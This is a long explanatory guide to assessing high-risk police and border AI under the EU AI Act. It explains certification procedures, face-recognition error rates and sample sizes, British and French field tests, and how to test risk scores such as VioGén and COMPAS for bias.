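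A large, well-chosen sample of searches measures a face-search system's ordinary error rate directly, and reading the source code would add little. But such a sample is unlikely to contain the patterned glasses, so sampling is a poor way to find rare or deliberate faults. For those faults, Google was wrong to claim, while lobbying on the draft Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

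*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because repeated queries produce concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves. It does not specify when an auditor needs more access. Annex VII falls short of this minimum, because an assessor who is satisfied with the company's tests can rely on them. Assessors should run at least some searches themselves in every assessment. They can justify this under point 4.4 by treating tests that nobody has repeated as unsatisfactory.

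The assessor should run the searches on machines that the company does not control. If the assessor sends photographs to the company's server instead, the company can see them and could return results from a different version of the software.

Trade secrets need not rule out deeper access. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms, confidentiality contracts, and interfaces that let a tester analyse a model's inner workings without being able to copy its parameters. An assessor could propose one of these in its reasoned request.

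### The decision and the certificate

The certificate names the company, identifies the system, and gives the assessor's conclusions and any conditions. The conditions can restrict the approval to what the assessor examined. For example, the authority could limit the certificate to one version of the software, to databases of up to a million people, and to a particular cut-off (the match score above which the software returns a name).

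If the assessor refuses to issue a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the system failed because of its training data, the assessor must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the system before applying again.

A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. The company can ask to extend it by up to four years at a time, and each extension requires a reassessment. The company's declaration of conformity must identify the certificate and the notified body, and the company must keep the declaration for ten years.

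Buyers should ask for the certificate, because the EU database will not contain it. Article 49(4) excludes the certificate's number, expiry date and scanned copy from the entries for police, migration and border systems, even though those entries are in the database's non-public section.

If the assessor has to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate because the system no longer complies, its response must be proportionate. For example, if a fault affects only night-time images, the assessor might restrict the certificate to images taken in daylight. A wrongful arrest is a good reason to test the system again, but it is not in itself a ground for suspension, since officers may have ignored the instructions.

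### Audits and changes after the sale

After approval, the assessor periodically audits the company to check that it still follows its procedures. Annex VII sets no interval between these audits. The company must let the assessor into the places where staff design, develop and test the software. The assessor may also choose to retest the certified system. A sensible routine would be to rerun the original test on the current version at each audit, using photographs the company has never seen.

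The company must tell the assessor about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and must do so in advance if the company is planning the change itself. The assessor then either approves the change through a supplement to the certificate or requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after every "substantial modification", even if only the current customer will use the modified system.

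Under Article 3(23), a change made after the sale is substantial if the company did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are not substantial if the company determined them in advance and described them in the technical file.

The first assessment therefore becomes the baseline for judging later changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that companies can choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment's scope. The paper discusses several borderline changes to a recruitment tool, and the table applies similar ones to face search. The answers are tentative because the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

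| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the software on newer photographs of the same kind | Probably not if the file planned for it; otherwise it depends on the effect, for example on error rates for different groups |
| The force lowers the cut-off in the settings | Probably not if the assessment covered the new value; otherwise quite possibly, because false matches may rise |
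| The company replaces the underlying model | Probably, unless the file described the replacement and how the company would test it |
| The company offers the same software for live video | Almost certainly, because the intended purpose changes |

A vendor could abuse the exception for planned changes by announcing "periodic improvements" and then treating every update as foreseen. Annex IV makes this harder by requiring the vendor to describe planned changes in detail, explain how the system will stay compliant, and include test reports. The assessor should insist on measurable limits. For example, retraining might count as planned only if the false positive rate stays below 1% for every group on a fixed set of test photographs.

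A police force that substantially modifies the software becomes its provider and needs its own assessment. The original company must then hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the force technical access for testing.

Some risks arise even when nobody has substantially modified any single system. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program's risk scores feed into several others. A routine update improves the first program but makes another less reliable, because that program was built around the old scores. The police could have the same problem if they sharpen stills with one program before searching with another. An update to the sharpening program might raise the number of false matches, even though the certified search software has not changed. A force that combines programs like this should repeat its tests whenever either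 one changes.

### What internal control leaves out

The provider of a system that scores the risk of re-offending follows Annex VI, which is less than a page long. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after the sale match that documentation.

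| Step | Annex VII | Annex VI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The assessor audits it | The provider checks its own |
| Technical file | The assessor examines it | The provider examines its own |
| Training and test data | The assessor can inspect them | No outside access |
| Testing | The assessor can demand more tests and must run its own if not satisfied | No outside tests |
| Trained model | The assessor can gain access as a last resort | No outside access |
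| Result | A certificate for up to four years and a declaration | A declaration only |
| After the sale | Periodic outside audits | No outside audits |
| Later changes | The assessor decides whether they need a new assessment | The provider decides |

An assessment that produces no certificate has no expiry date. A re-offending score sold in 2028 could still be in use in 2040 under the same assessment, provided that nobody substantially modifies the score. The provider must still monitor its performance, and a supervisor can intervene, but no outsider has to review it on a fixed date. The provider also avoids paying for a new assessment whenever it decides that an update is not substantial.

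Jacobs and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, explain that a one-time product check cannot settle whether an AI system complies if the system keeps learning or if its behaviour is hard to predict from an inspection. Assessors also need to examine how the organisation handles changes and unexpected events, and only repeated checks can show whether it follows its own rules. Annex VII largely meets these conditions, whereas Annex VI requires only one check of the procedures.

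One concern is that feedback can make a system more biased over time. Suppose police watch people with high re-offending scores more closely and therefore detect more of their offences. If the provider retrains the system on those records, the same people may score even higher, even if they offend no more often than others. A test before the sale could not detect this, because the records did not yet exist.

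An audit of procedures is not enough either, because it does not test the product. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the Commission's Omnibus proposal because, for AI in regulated products, it added an audit of quality management but deleted the provisions on examining and testing the AI system. Under the proposal, an assessor could have approved an AI system without testing it where the product law relies on quality assurance alone.

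The new Article 43(3) in the final text requires an assessment of quality management and applies points 4.3 to 4.5 of Annex VII, which cover access to data, further tests and access to the model. These provisions could matter for a wireless face scanner that follows the procedure for radio equipment. Police scoring tools still do not need an outside audit or product check.

### Signs of a weak assessment

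A police buyer, a defence lawyer or a judge can often spot a weak assessment without technical training. These are the main warning signs, and most of them apply to internal control too:

- Only the provider ran tests. This is lawful even under Annex VII, but it means that the company chose the photographs, the settings and perhaps which results to report.
- The test report names no model version. The technical file must identify the version, and without it nobody can tell whether the force is using the software that the assessor examined.
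- The people in the test differ from those the police will search for. Good results on adult volunteers facing the camera reveal little about teenagers filmed from above.
- The report gives only an overall accuracy figure. Annex IV also asks for the accuracy for the specific groups on which the force will use the system.
- The cut-off in the test differs from the one the officers use, or the report leaves it out.
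- The test reports have no date or signature, so a buyer cannot check whether the company set its thresholds before it saw the results.
- The assessor does not explain what access it had. "Independently assessed" could mean that it ran 50,000 searches or that it read a summary, and Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing this.
- The list of planned changes is so broad that it would cover almost any update.

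Some of these faults are easy to fix. A company with good records can supply a missing version number or signature in a day. But if it tested the wrong people or used the wrong cut-off, it has to rerun the tests, and the force should not start using the system until it has seen the new results.

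## How to test face recognition and video analysis

Face-search software converts each face into a list of numbers called a template. In a search, it compares the template from an officer's still image with every template in the database, scores each comparison for similarity, and ranks the photographs by score. An assessor testing the software has to turn thousands of these scores into error rates.

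The force's settings determine how many of those photographs the officer sees. The software can return a fixed number of candidates, however poor their scores, or only those that score above a threshold, the cut-off that a certificate should name. Scores have no common scale, so a threshold means nothing without the product's name and version. *Face Recognition*, by Grother (2026) of the US standards institute NIST, compares two photographs of John Lennon using several products. Two of them found a strong match, but one gave it a score of 6,803.72 and the other 0.4118.

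### The two error rates

A search can fail in two ways, depending on whether the person in the still is in the database:

- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people outside the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people outside the database.
- False negative identification rate (FNIR) = searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person ÷ all searches for people in the database.

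NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) writes these rates as FPIR(N, T) and FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people in the database, T is the threshold, and R is the number of candidates the officer looks at. A vendor that quotes "99.9% accuracy" without these three numbers has told the buyer very little. Without a threshold, the software always returns candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% and the officer has to reject every wrong candidate.

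Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. The UK's national measurement institute measured this trade-off for Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the software that searches Britain's Police National Database. The figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025):

| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate |
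|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds one to two more of every hundred people who are in the database, but produces more than ten times as many false positives. A vendor can therefore advertise almost any value for either error rate if nobody asks for the other rate at the same threshold.

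### Larger and differently composed databases

Suppose f is the chance that the photographs of two different people score above the threshold. A search of N people avoids a false positive only if all N comparisons come out right, which gives:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is small, the false positive rate is close to N × f, so a database ten times as large produces about ten times as many false positives. Grother gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and software with an f of one in a million. The false positive rate is one in 2,000, so if 10,000 people visit in a day, about five will set off a false alert.

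With the same f, 63% of searches of the face-search company's database of a million custody photographs would produce a false positive. To meet the company's limit of 1%, f has to be about one in 100 million. Some products adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the database grows, so the assessor should test with a database of the size the force will use.

At a fixed threshold, a larger database has little effect on misses, because the right person's score stays the same. But that person may drop off a short candidate list if enough lookalikes score higher. To limit false positives, operators often raise the threshold as the database grows, which makes them miss more people.

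The value of f also differs between groups. Grother's second example is a database of 100,000 people. For the 20,000 in the first group, f is one in 100,000, and for the 80,000 in the second it is one in 10 million. He assumes that nobody matches someone from the other group. A thousand searches for people from each group produce about 200 false positives in the first group and eight in the second. The gap would widen if the force added more people from the first group to the database.

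### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even with a low false positive rate, most alerts can be false when few of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system finds 90% of those 10 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
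- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 = about 100
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9 ÷ 109 = about 8%

The vendor can truthfully say that the system makes the right decision about 99.9% of passers-by, even though eleven out of twelve alerts will identify the wrong person. If 100 of the passers-by were on the watchlist, nearly half the alerts would be correct with the same software. The share of correct alerts therefore depends on the particular deployment, so a certificate cannot state it as a property of the product. A force can estimate this share from the two error rates and a guess at how many wanted people will pass.

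The same arithmetic applies to searches of recorded images, but the figures are usually less extreme because officers search for someone they already suspect of an offence, and many of those people have been in custody before.

### How many searches a test needs

Suppose the limit on the false positive rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent searches would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 searches. A tester who runs 3,000 searches without a false positive can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Dividing three by the limit gives about the number of searches needed, hence the 300 searches for a limit of 1%.

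One error raises the requirement to about 4,750 searches, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. Planning for the minimum of 3,000 searches is risky for the vendor, because a product with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing them without an error.

If the tester has to show the result separately for each of ten population groups, the test needs about 30,000 searches in total, because the error rate in one group is weak evidence of the rate in another. This gives 95% confidence for each group on its own. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the tester needs about 5,300 searches per group.

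Independence between trials causes the most trouble in practice. Ten photographs of one woman are not ten independent trials, because if one of them resembles a stranger in the database, the others probably do too. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,914 searches for only 401 people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, its reported margin of error is about what 1,000 independent searches would give. At 0.90 it saw no false positives, which would put the true rate below 0.08% if the searches were independent. If each person counts as one trial, the result only supports an upper limit of about 0.75%.

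### NIST's benchmarks

NIST runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Vendors submit their software, and NIST tests it on photographs that the vendors never see. The tests are free and open to companies from any country. They use databases of up to 12 million people, which makes them large enough to measure very rare errors.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its software came first in the August 2026 results for every type of search with police mugshots, including one against 12 million people. It also says its errors on visa and border photographs fell by more than 40% compared with its 2025 submission. The company chose which results to report, and it gives rankings and improvements but not error rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) does give an error rate, though the figure is two years old. It reports that NEC's software missed 0.15% of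 people at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

In a less formal test, Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with later photographs of himself. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score even when he had turned his head 90 degrees from the camera. He concludes that a search with a recent, leading product will succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable.

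Those conditions exclude many real cases. Ageing matters most for people whom the police photographed when they were young. Software that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photographs were taken in their early teens, ten years before the search. Poor images can cause false positives as well as misses. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against the wrong person. A force that searches with tiny faces from shop cameras may therefore get more wrong names, when its officers would expect no match.

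False match rates can differ greatly between groups at the same threshold. For software that Innovatrics submitted in 2023, the chance of a false match between two Polish men aged 20 to 35 was about one in 16,000. It was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These figures are for one-to-one comparisons, and searching a whole database would multiply them. Products vary widely, so an assessor should look up the particular algorithm before assuming that a vendor has this problem.

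NIST works outside EU law. Its results can help an assessor judge what the state of the art is, but they give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Grother notes that the benchmarks are not a form of certification.

### The British police tests

The National Physical Laboratory's tests are closer to police work than NIST's, though neither was carried out under EU law. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that police in London and South Wales used on live video. Volunteers walked past police cameras, so the tester knew who should set off an alert. At a threshold of 0.6, the system found 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. About one passer-by in 6,000 set off a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, as the formula for larger databases predicts.

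In the example with 100,000 passers-by, those rates would give about 17 false alerts with the longer list and two with the shorter one. If 10 wanted people still walked past, about a third of the alerts would be correct with the longer list and more than four in five with the shorter. A shorter watchlist may protect innocent passers-by from false alerts more than better software would.

The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* found settings at which the live system showed no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. This is encouraging, but errors as rare as one in 6,000 give a tester few cases to compare, so a real difference can easily go undetected.

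The later test of the national database search found clear differences. The photographs came from a set that London's Metropolitan Police collected in 2022. It showed 401 people, including agency actors and extras and some teenage police cadets, in pictures ranging from custody-style portraits to selfies. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

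With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rates were:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Almost none of these groups has a rate close to the overall 2.7%. The difference between Black women and Black men is statistically significant, but the difference between Asian women and Asian men is not. People under 42 also had significantly more false positives than older people.

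Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black people. At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences at this threshold, but the test included only 60 Black women. An assessor should treat such a result from a test of this size as inconclusive and ask for a test with more people.

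The laboratory argues that a false match in a search of recorded images harms the person in the database whose name comes up, while the unknown person in the still is not directly affected. It therefore also looked at who appears on candidate lists. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the mix of searches followed arrest figures, in which Black women are rare, their share fell to 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people the police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. This is right about the composition of the lists, but a Black woman in the database whose photograph resembles a suspect's still risks a false match.

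The test images were also much better than most images used as evidence. Volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and the photographers retook blurred pictures. The real database may also be much larger than 180,000. The results are probably a good guide to the differences between groups, but they probably overstate how accurate searches with stills from shop cameras would be.

These findings were published on 5 December 2025 (APCC, 2025). In the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, officials say they are confident that training and police procedures protect the public from the bias. They also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter and expected its inspection to start by the end of March 2026. The inspection is the more useful response, because the laboratory did not test whether the training and procedures work.

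### France's video analysis at the Olympics

Video analysis is used to detect events rather than identify people. France allowed it at large public events under a law of May 2023, and police, transport companies and the city of Cannes tried it before, during and after the 2024 Olympics. The software was meant to detect intruders, people or vehicles going the wrong way, crowding, crowd surges, abandoned objects, weapons, fires and people who had fallen. The law excluded face recognition and all biometric identification, according to *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

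The trial took place in the EU but before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, and its evaluation was not a conformity assessment. Software that only counts or detects people would not be remote biometric identification under the Act, and some of these uses may not be high-risk.

An independent committee followed the trial and published its findings in the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The most complete figures come from RATP, the Paris transport company, during the Olympics:

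| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Crowding | 305 | 41 | 1 |

An alert can be technically correct and still waste time, for example when it flags a maintenance worker entering a closed area. The national railway, SNCF, found the same with abandoned objects. Of its 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false, often because the software mistook station furniture or puddles for luggage. Another 81 were correct but flagged objects such as cleaning equipment, which left 21 of interest.

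Results for the other events were mixed:

- Wrong-way movement: during the Paralympics, the Paris police counted 21 alerts, none of them false.
- Crowd surges: operators set the software to react only to very fast movement, so it raised almost no alerts and nobody could judge its performance.
- Weapons: only Cannes tried this. The software mistook outstretched arms for guns and missed some of the officers' own weapons. It improved after the city lowered its cameras and the vendor adjusted the settings.
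- Fires and fallen people: performance was very poor. The software took illuminated signs for flames and, in Cannes, a pavement for a person on the ground.

The system raised 37,194 alarms at the Cannes film festival. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. The committee also found that the software sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects. A test that counted only the total number of false alerts would not distinguish that error from misreading a puddle.

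All these figures are shares of alerts, like the 8% in the earlier example. They are not false positive rates, because nobody counted the moments when the software correctly gave no alert. The lack of data on missed events is an even bigger gap. To count them, people would have had to watch the same video and note each event the software missed, and most operators did not do this. The committee had asked several times for checks on samples, and would also have liked staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag or starting a small fire.

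The law allowed the trial to run until 31 March 2025. In February 2025 the French Sénat found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons for extending the trial. According to *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026), neither members of parliament nor the committee thought the software had contributed significantly to security at the Games. A longer trial would need regular staged events and a count of the events the software missed before anyone could decide whether to keep the system.

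### Laboratory, staged and live tests

| | Laboratory | Staged | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Stored images | Volunteers or actors in front of real cameras | Ordinary operations |
| Does the tester know the right answers? | Yes | Yes | Often only for alerts, after someone checks them |
| Typical size | Thousands to millions of searches | Hundreds or thousands of trials | Large, but the tester cannot control who appears |
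| Best at finding | Rare false matches and differences between groups | Missed people and events | Problems with cameras, weather and workload |
| Main weakness | Images may be too good | Volunteers may behave unnaturally | Misses remain invisible |

Laboratory tests are the only practical way to show very low error rates, because a field test cannot include 30,000 volunteers. But the French committee found that results on site differed from those in the pre-contract laboratory tests. The distance to the camera, the light and local furniture affected performance. Operators had set up some cameras in good weather and had to switch them off when heavy rain came at the start of the Games. At one site, branches and insects set off intrusion alerts.

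In Mansfield's method, known volunteers walk past police cameras. This combines some strengths of staged and live testing, because the tester knows who should match and the lighting and camera angles are those of real police work. Separate legal rules apply to such tests on the public.

An assessor of the face-search system can combine methods. A sensible order is to measure rare false matches in the laboratory, then film volunteers walking through several shops and search with the stills, and then compare those results with the force's own logs after deployment. If the software finds 98% of people in the laboratory and 80% in the shops, the instructions for searching with shop stills should include the 80% figure.

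### Keeping test images from vendors

A vendor that has the test photographs can train its software on them, which raises the software's score even if it is no better at recognising anyone else. The vendor can also, without retraining the software, choose the lowest threshold that happens to produce no false positives on that set. Either practice makes the test useless for predicting how well the software will work on other people. An honest vendor may train on the test photographs by accident if they have reached the internet.

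NIST therefore keeps its photographs secret and tests each product as a black box. The need for secrecy is another reason for assessors to run the software on their own machines.

A secret test set also becomes less secret with reuse. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* explains that the evaluation reused the method and data from the 2023 study. In that evaluation, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a second live system. It had already used the same photographs to test Cognitec's product and the Idemia algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) describes as the choice for Britain's new national matching service. Using one set makes the four products easier to compare. But vendors can learn a little more about the set from each published result, and test results from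 the same 401 people now influence several purchases.

Many of those people came from acting agencies, and actors' portraits are often online, so a vendor that trains on pictures from the web may already have used their faces without seeing the test set. A tester can reduce this risk by recruiting people with few public photographs, replacing part of the set every year and holding some images back for a surprise retest. If a product does much worse on the new images than on the old ones, the tester should discard the old result.

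Vendors need some feedback to fix faults. The tester can give them error rates by group and type of image, along with a few practice photographs from outside the test set. It should not tell them which test images the system got wrong for as long as it plans to reuse those images.

### The officer's decision after an alert

The laboratory tested the database search but not what officers do with the candidates it returns. More than one officer typically reviews them. The Home Office states that trained operators, not the algorithm, will make the decisions in Britain's new matching service. Researchers who gave evidence to the UK Parliament agree that people make the final identification from the candidate lists. If so, the test does not cover the final identification.

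Grother notes that comparing photographs of strangers is hard and that software is now far better at it than people are, especially people who are tired, untrained or short of time. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins, or when a small feature such as a scar rules someone out. Grother also cites the arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches returned the wrong man.

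The face-search company's limit of 1% assumes that officers accept only one false match in ten. An assessor can test this by giving officers realistic candidate lists, many of which do not contain the right person, and counting how often they pick somebody anyway. If officers reject every candidate on 29 lists that do not contain the right person, the assessor can be 95% confident that they accept fewer than one false match in ten. A useful test would need several hundred lists, because officers differ and some will make mistakes.

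The officers should work with their usual time limits and should not know which lists are part of the test. The lists should also include the software's most convincing false matches, because people who score above the threshold look like the suspect and are harder for an officer to reject than a random stranger.

Ordinary error rates also leave out people who try to beat the system. The volunteers in the British database test posed willingly for their photographs. A suspect may hide his face, and an impostor may submit a passport photograph that blends two people's features so that both can use the document. Article 15 requires the system to resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses, so the assessor has to test for such attacks separately, by paying people to try to defeat the system.

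## How to test tools that score people or judge evidence

A tester of face-search software usually knows who is in each photograph, but a tester of a re-offending score has to rely on police and court records, which show only whom the police caught. Someone who commits three burglaries without being caught appears in those records as not having re-offended. Testing the score on more people does not solve this, because the extra records come from the same police.

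### Biased records and missing outcomes

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but police patrol the first more heavily and record 60 offences there and only 30 in the second. A vendor trains a tool on these records, and it predicts 60 and 30 for the following year. Police then record exactly those numbers, so the tool passes its accuracy test even though it wrongly rates the first district as twice as risky, while a tool that correctly rated the districts equally would fail.

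The feedback that can distort re-offending scores can also widen this gap. If the force moves patrols because of the tool and then records 70 offences in the first district and 25 in the second, the retrained tool will rate the first district nearly three times as risky as the second.

An assessor can look for this by comparing police records with sources that depend less on patrols, such as victim surveys, hospital records and insurance claims. Suppose the two districts have similar numbers of car thefts, which owners usually report, but very different numbers of drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. The difference in drug offences may then come from the patrols.

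Other tools have other gaps:

| Tool | What the records show | What they leave out | A better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-offending score | New arrests or convictions | Offences the police never discovered | Offences that victims nearly always report |
| Victim-risk score | New reports of violence | Violence that victims do not report | Follow-up interviews by someone outside the police |
| Visa-risk tool | Overstays among people admitted | What refused applicants would have done | Admitting a random sample of borderline applicants |
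| Dialect recognition | Earlier decisions on applicants' origin | Errors in those decisions | Recordings of speakers with documented origins |
| False-complaint detector | Complaints the police judged false | False complaints they believed, and true ones they did not | Cases with independent proof, such as video |
| Detector of edited photographs | Few confirmed cases | Edits that nobody noticed | Photographs that the tester has edited |

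A visa tool's flags can be impossible to check, because applicants who are refused a visa have no chance to overstay. Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 applicants and the visa office refuses them all. Of the 800 people it admits, 40 overstay. The tester can count those 40 as misses, but cannot tell how many of the 200 refused applicants would have overstayed.

Jones and Lanneau report that the EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. If the test uses earlier asylum decisions as the right answers, a tool that agrees with 95% of them may be repeating officials' mistakes. Recordings of volunteers with documented origins are better evidence, but people who have lived in several countries may have a mixed way of speaking that matches none of the recordings. An expert interviewed for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*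 (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, warned that if such a system gets a dialect wrong, the authorities will presume that the applicant is lying.

The same study covers a tool that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false, mostly in reports of theft and burglary where the police suspect insurance fraud. The tool analyses text written by officers, and one expert pointed out that officers may introduce bias into it. An officer who doubts a story may describe it differently, so the tool could be detecting the officer's doubt rather than a lie. Experts also thought the tool might disadvantage tourists, immigrants and others who do not speak the language well.

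Software that detects edited photographs is much easier to test, because the tester can edit half the pictures and record which ones were edited. The test covers only the editing methods the tester used, so testers need to repeat it as new methods appear.

### How acting on a score changes the outcome

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that how often officers reassess a woman's situation depends on her risk level. A high score can lead to protection that prevents an attack, which makes the score look wrong afterwards. It also leads to more meetings with the police, who may then hear about incidents they would otherwise have missed, and those incidents make the score look right.

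Suppose a tool rates 1,000 women as high-risk, and 200 of them would suffer another attack if the police did nothing. Protection prevents half of those attacks, leaving 100. Another 1,000 women get a medium rating and no extra protection, and 100 of them suffer another attack. The recorded attack rate is 10% in both groups, so a tester might conclude that the score is worthless, even though the women rated high-risk were in twice as much danger without protection.

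The safest way to avoid this problem is to apply the tool to files from before its introduction, when nobody could act on its scores. Those files may lack some of the answers the tool needs, and officers at the time also protected the women they were worried about. A force can also introduce the tool in different areas at different times and compare those areas. It would be wrong to withhold protection from women the force believes are in danger to test the score.

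### Calibration and errors by group

A re-offending score is calibrated if about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk re-offend, and likewise for every other value. Testers should check this separately for each group. They should also measure the false positive rate (the share of non-re-offenders whom the tool rated high-risk) and the false negative rate (the share of re-offenders whom it rated low-risk).

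These measures can conflict. Take a tool with two ratings, under which 60% of high-risk people and 10% of low-risk people re-offend, in both of two groups of 1,000:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who re-offend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk | 800, of whom 480 re-offend | 200, of whom 120 re-offend |
| Rated low-risk | 200, of whom 20 re-offend | 800, of whom 80 re-offend |
| False positive rate | 320 ÷ 500 = 64% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
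| False negative rate | 20 ÷ 500 = 4% | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated for both groups. But among people who stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than six times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B.

Better engineering cannot fully remove this conflict. Let p be the share of a group who re-offend (the base rate), v the share of high ratings that are correct, and m the false negative rate. In a group of N people, the tool correctly gives a high rating to N × p × (1 − m) of them. For each correct high rating there are (1 − v) ÷ v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the N × (1 − p) people who do not re-offend gives:

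False positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or never gives a re-offender a high rating. This was the central issue in a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of re-offending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not re-offend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a higher-risk rating. The vendor replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups.

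The AI Act lets the provider choose the measure, and the provider should base that choice on the harm that errors could cause. If a high rating can keep someone in prison, unequal false positive rates matter most. For a victim-risk score, a false negative may leave a woman without protection, so a large gap in false negative rates between groups should weigh more heavily.

Base rates also come from records. If police detect a larger share of the offences in group A, part of the difference between 500 and 200 is due to policing. The tool can then be calibrated to the records for both groups but not to what people actually did, and the calibration test will not reveal this.

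### The audit of VioGén

The best-known outside evaluations of police scoring, crime prediction and lie detection predate the AI Act, so none is a conformity assessment. The evaluators had very different levels of access.

VioGén, which Spain launched in 2007, calculates a risk score from a questionnaire that police fill in with the woman who reports the violence. Officers may change the result. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, asked the interior ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress intervened. Eticas offered to do a free, confidential internal audit, but it never took place. Eticas therefore produced *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) without the code or the data. Over seven months, Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence, studied published material and the experiences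 of survivors, their lawyers and support groups.

Its most quoted figure is that officers leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases. The figure comes from a 2014 source and was already old when Eticas used it. It does not show that officers defer blindly, because they would rarely need to change scores that were usually right. But if they hardly ever change scores, their review is a weak safeguard. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when they are busy.

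According to Eticas' audit summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with the system and 35% knew their risk score. These women may not be typical of everyone VioGén has assessed. Even so, testers can find some faults only through interviews, not from the code. For example, a woman may have misunderstood a question or been too frightened to answer it fully.

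Eticas also found that 71 women killed by current or former partners between 2003 and 2021 had received a score of medium, low or negligible, ABC News reports. Each of these deaths deserves an investigation, but the total does not show how well the score works. If 90% of all women assessed get one of these ratings, the score is useless for predicting homicide if they account for 90% of the killings, but if they account for only 30%, the higher ratings are capturing many of the women in most danger. For each rating, a tester needs the number of women who received it, the number killed and the protection they received.

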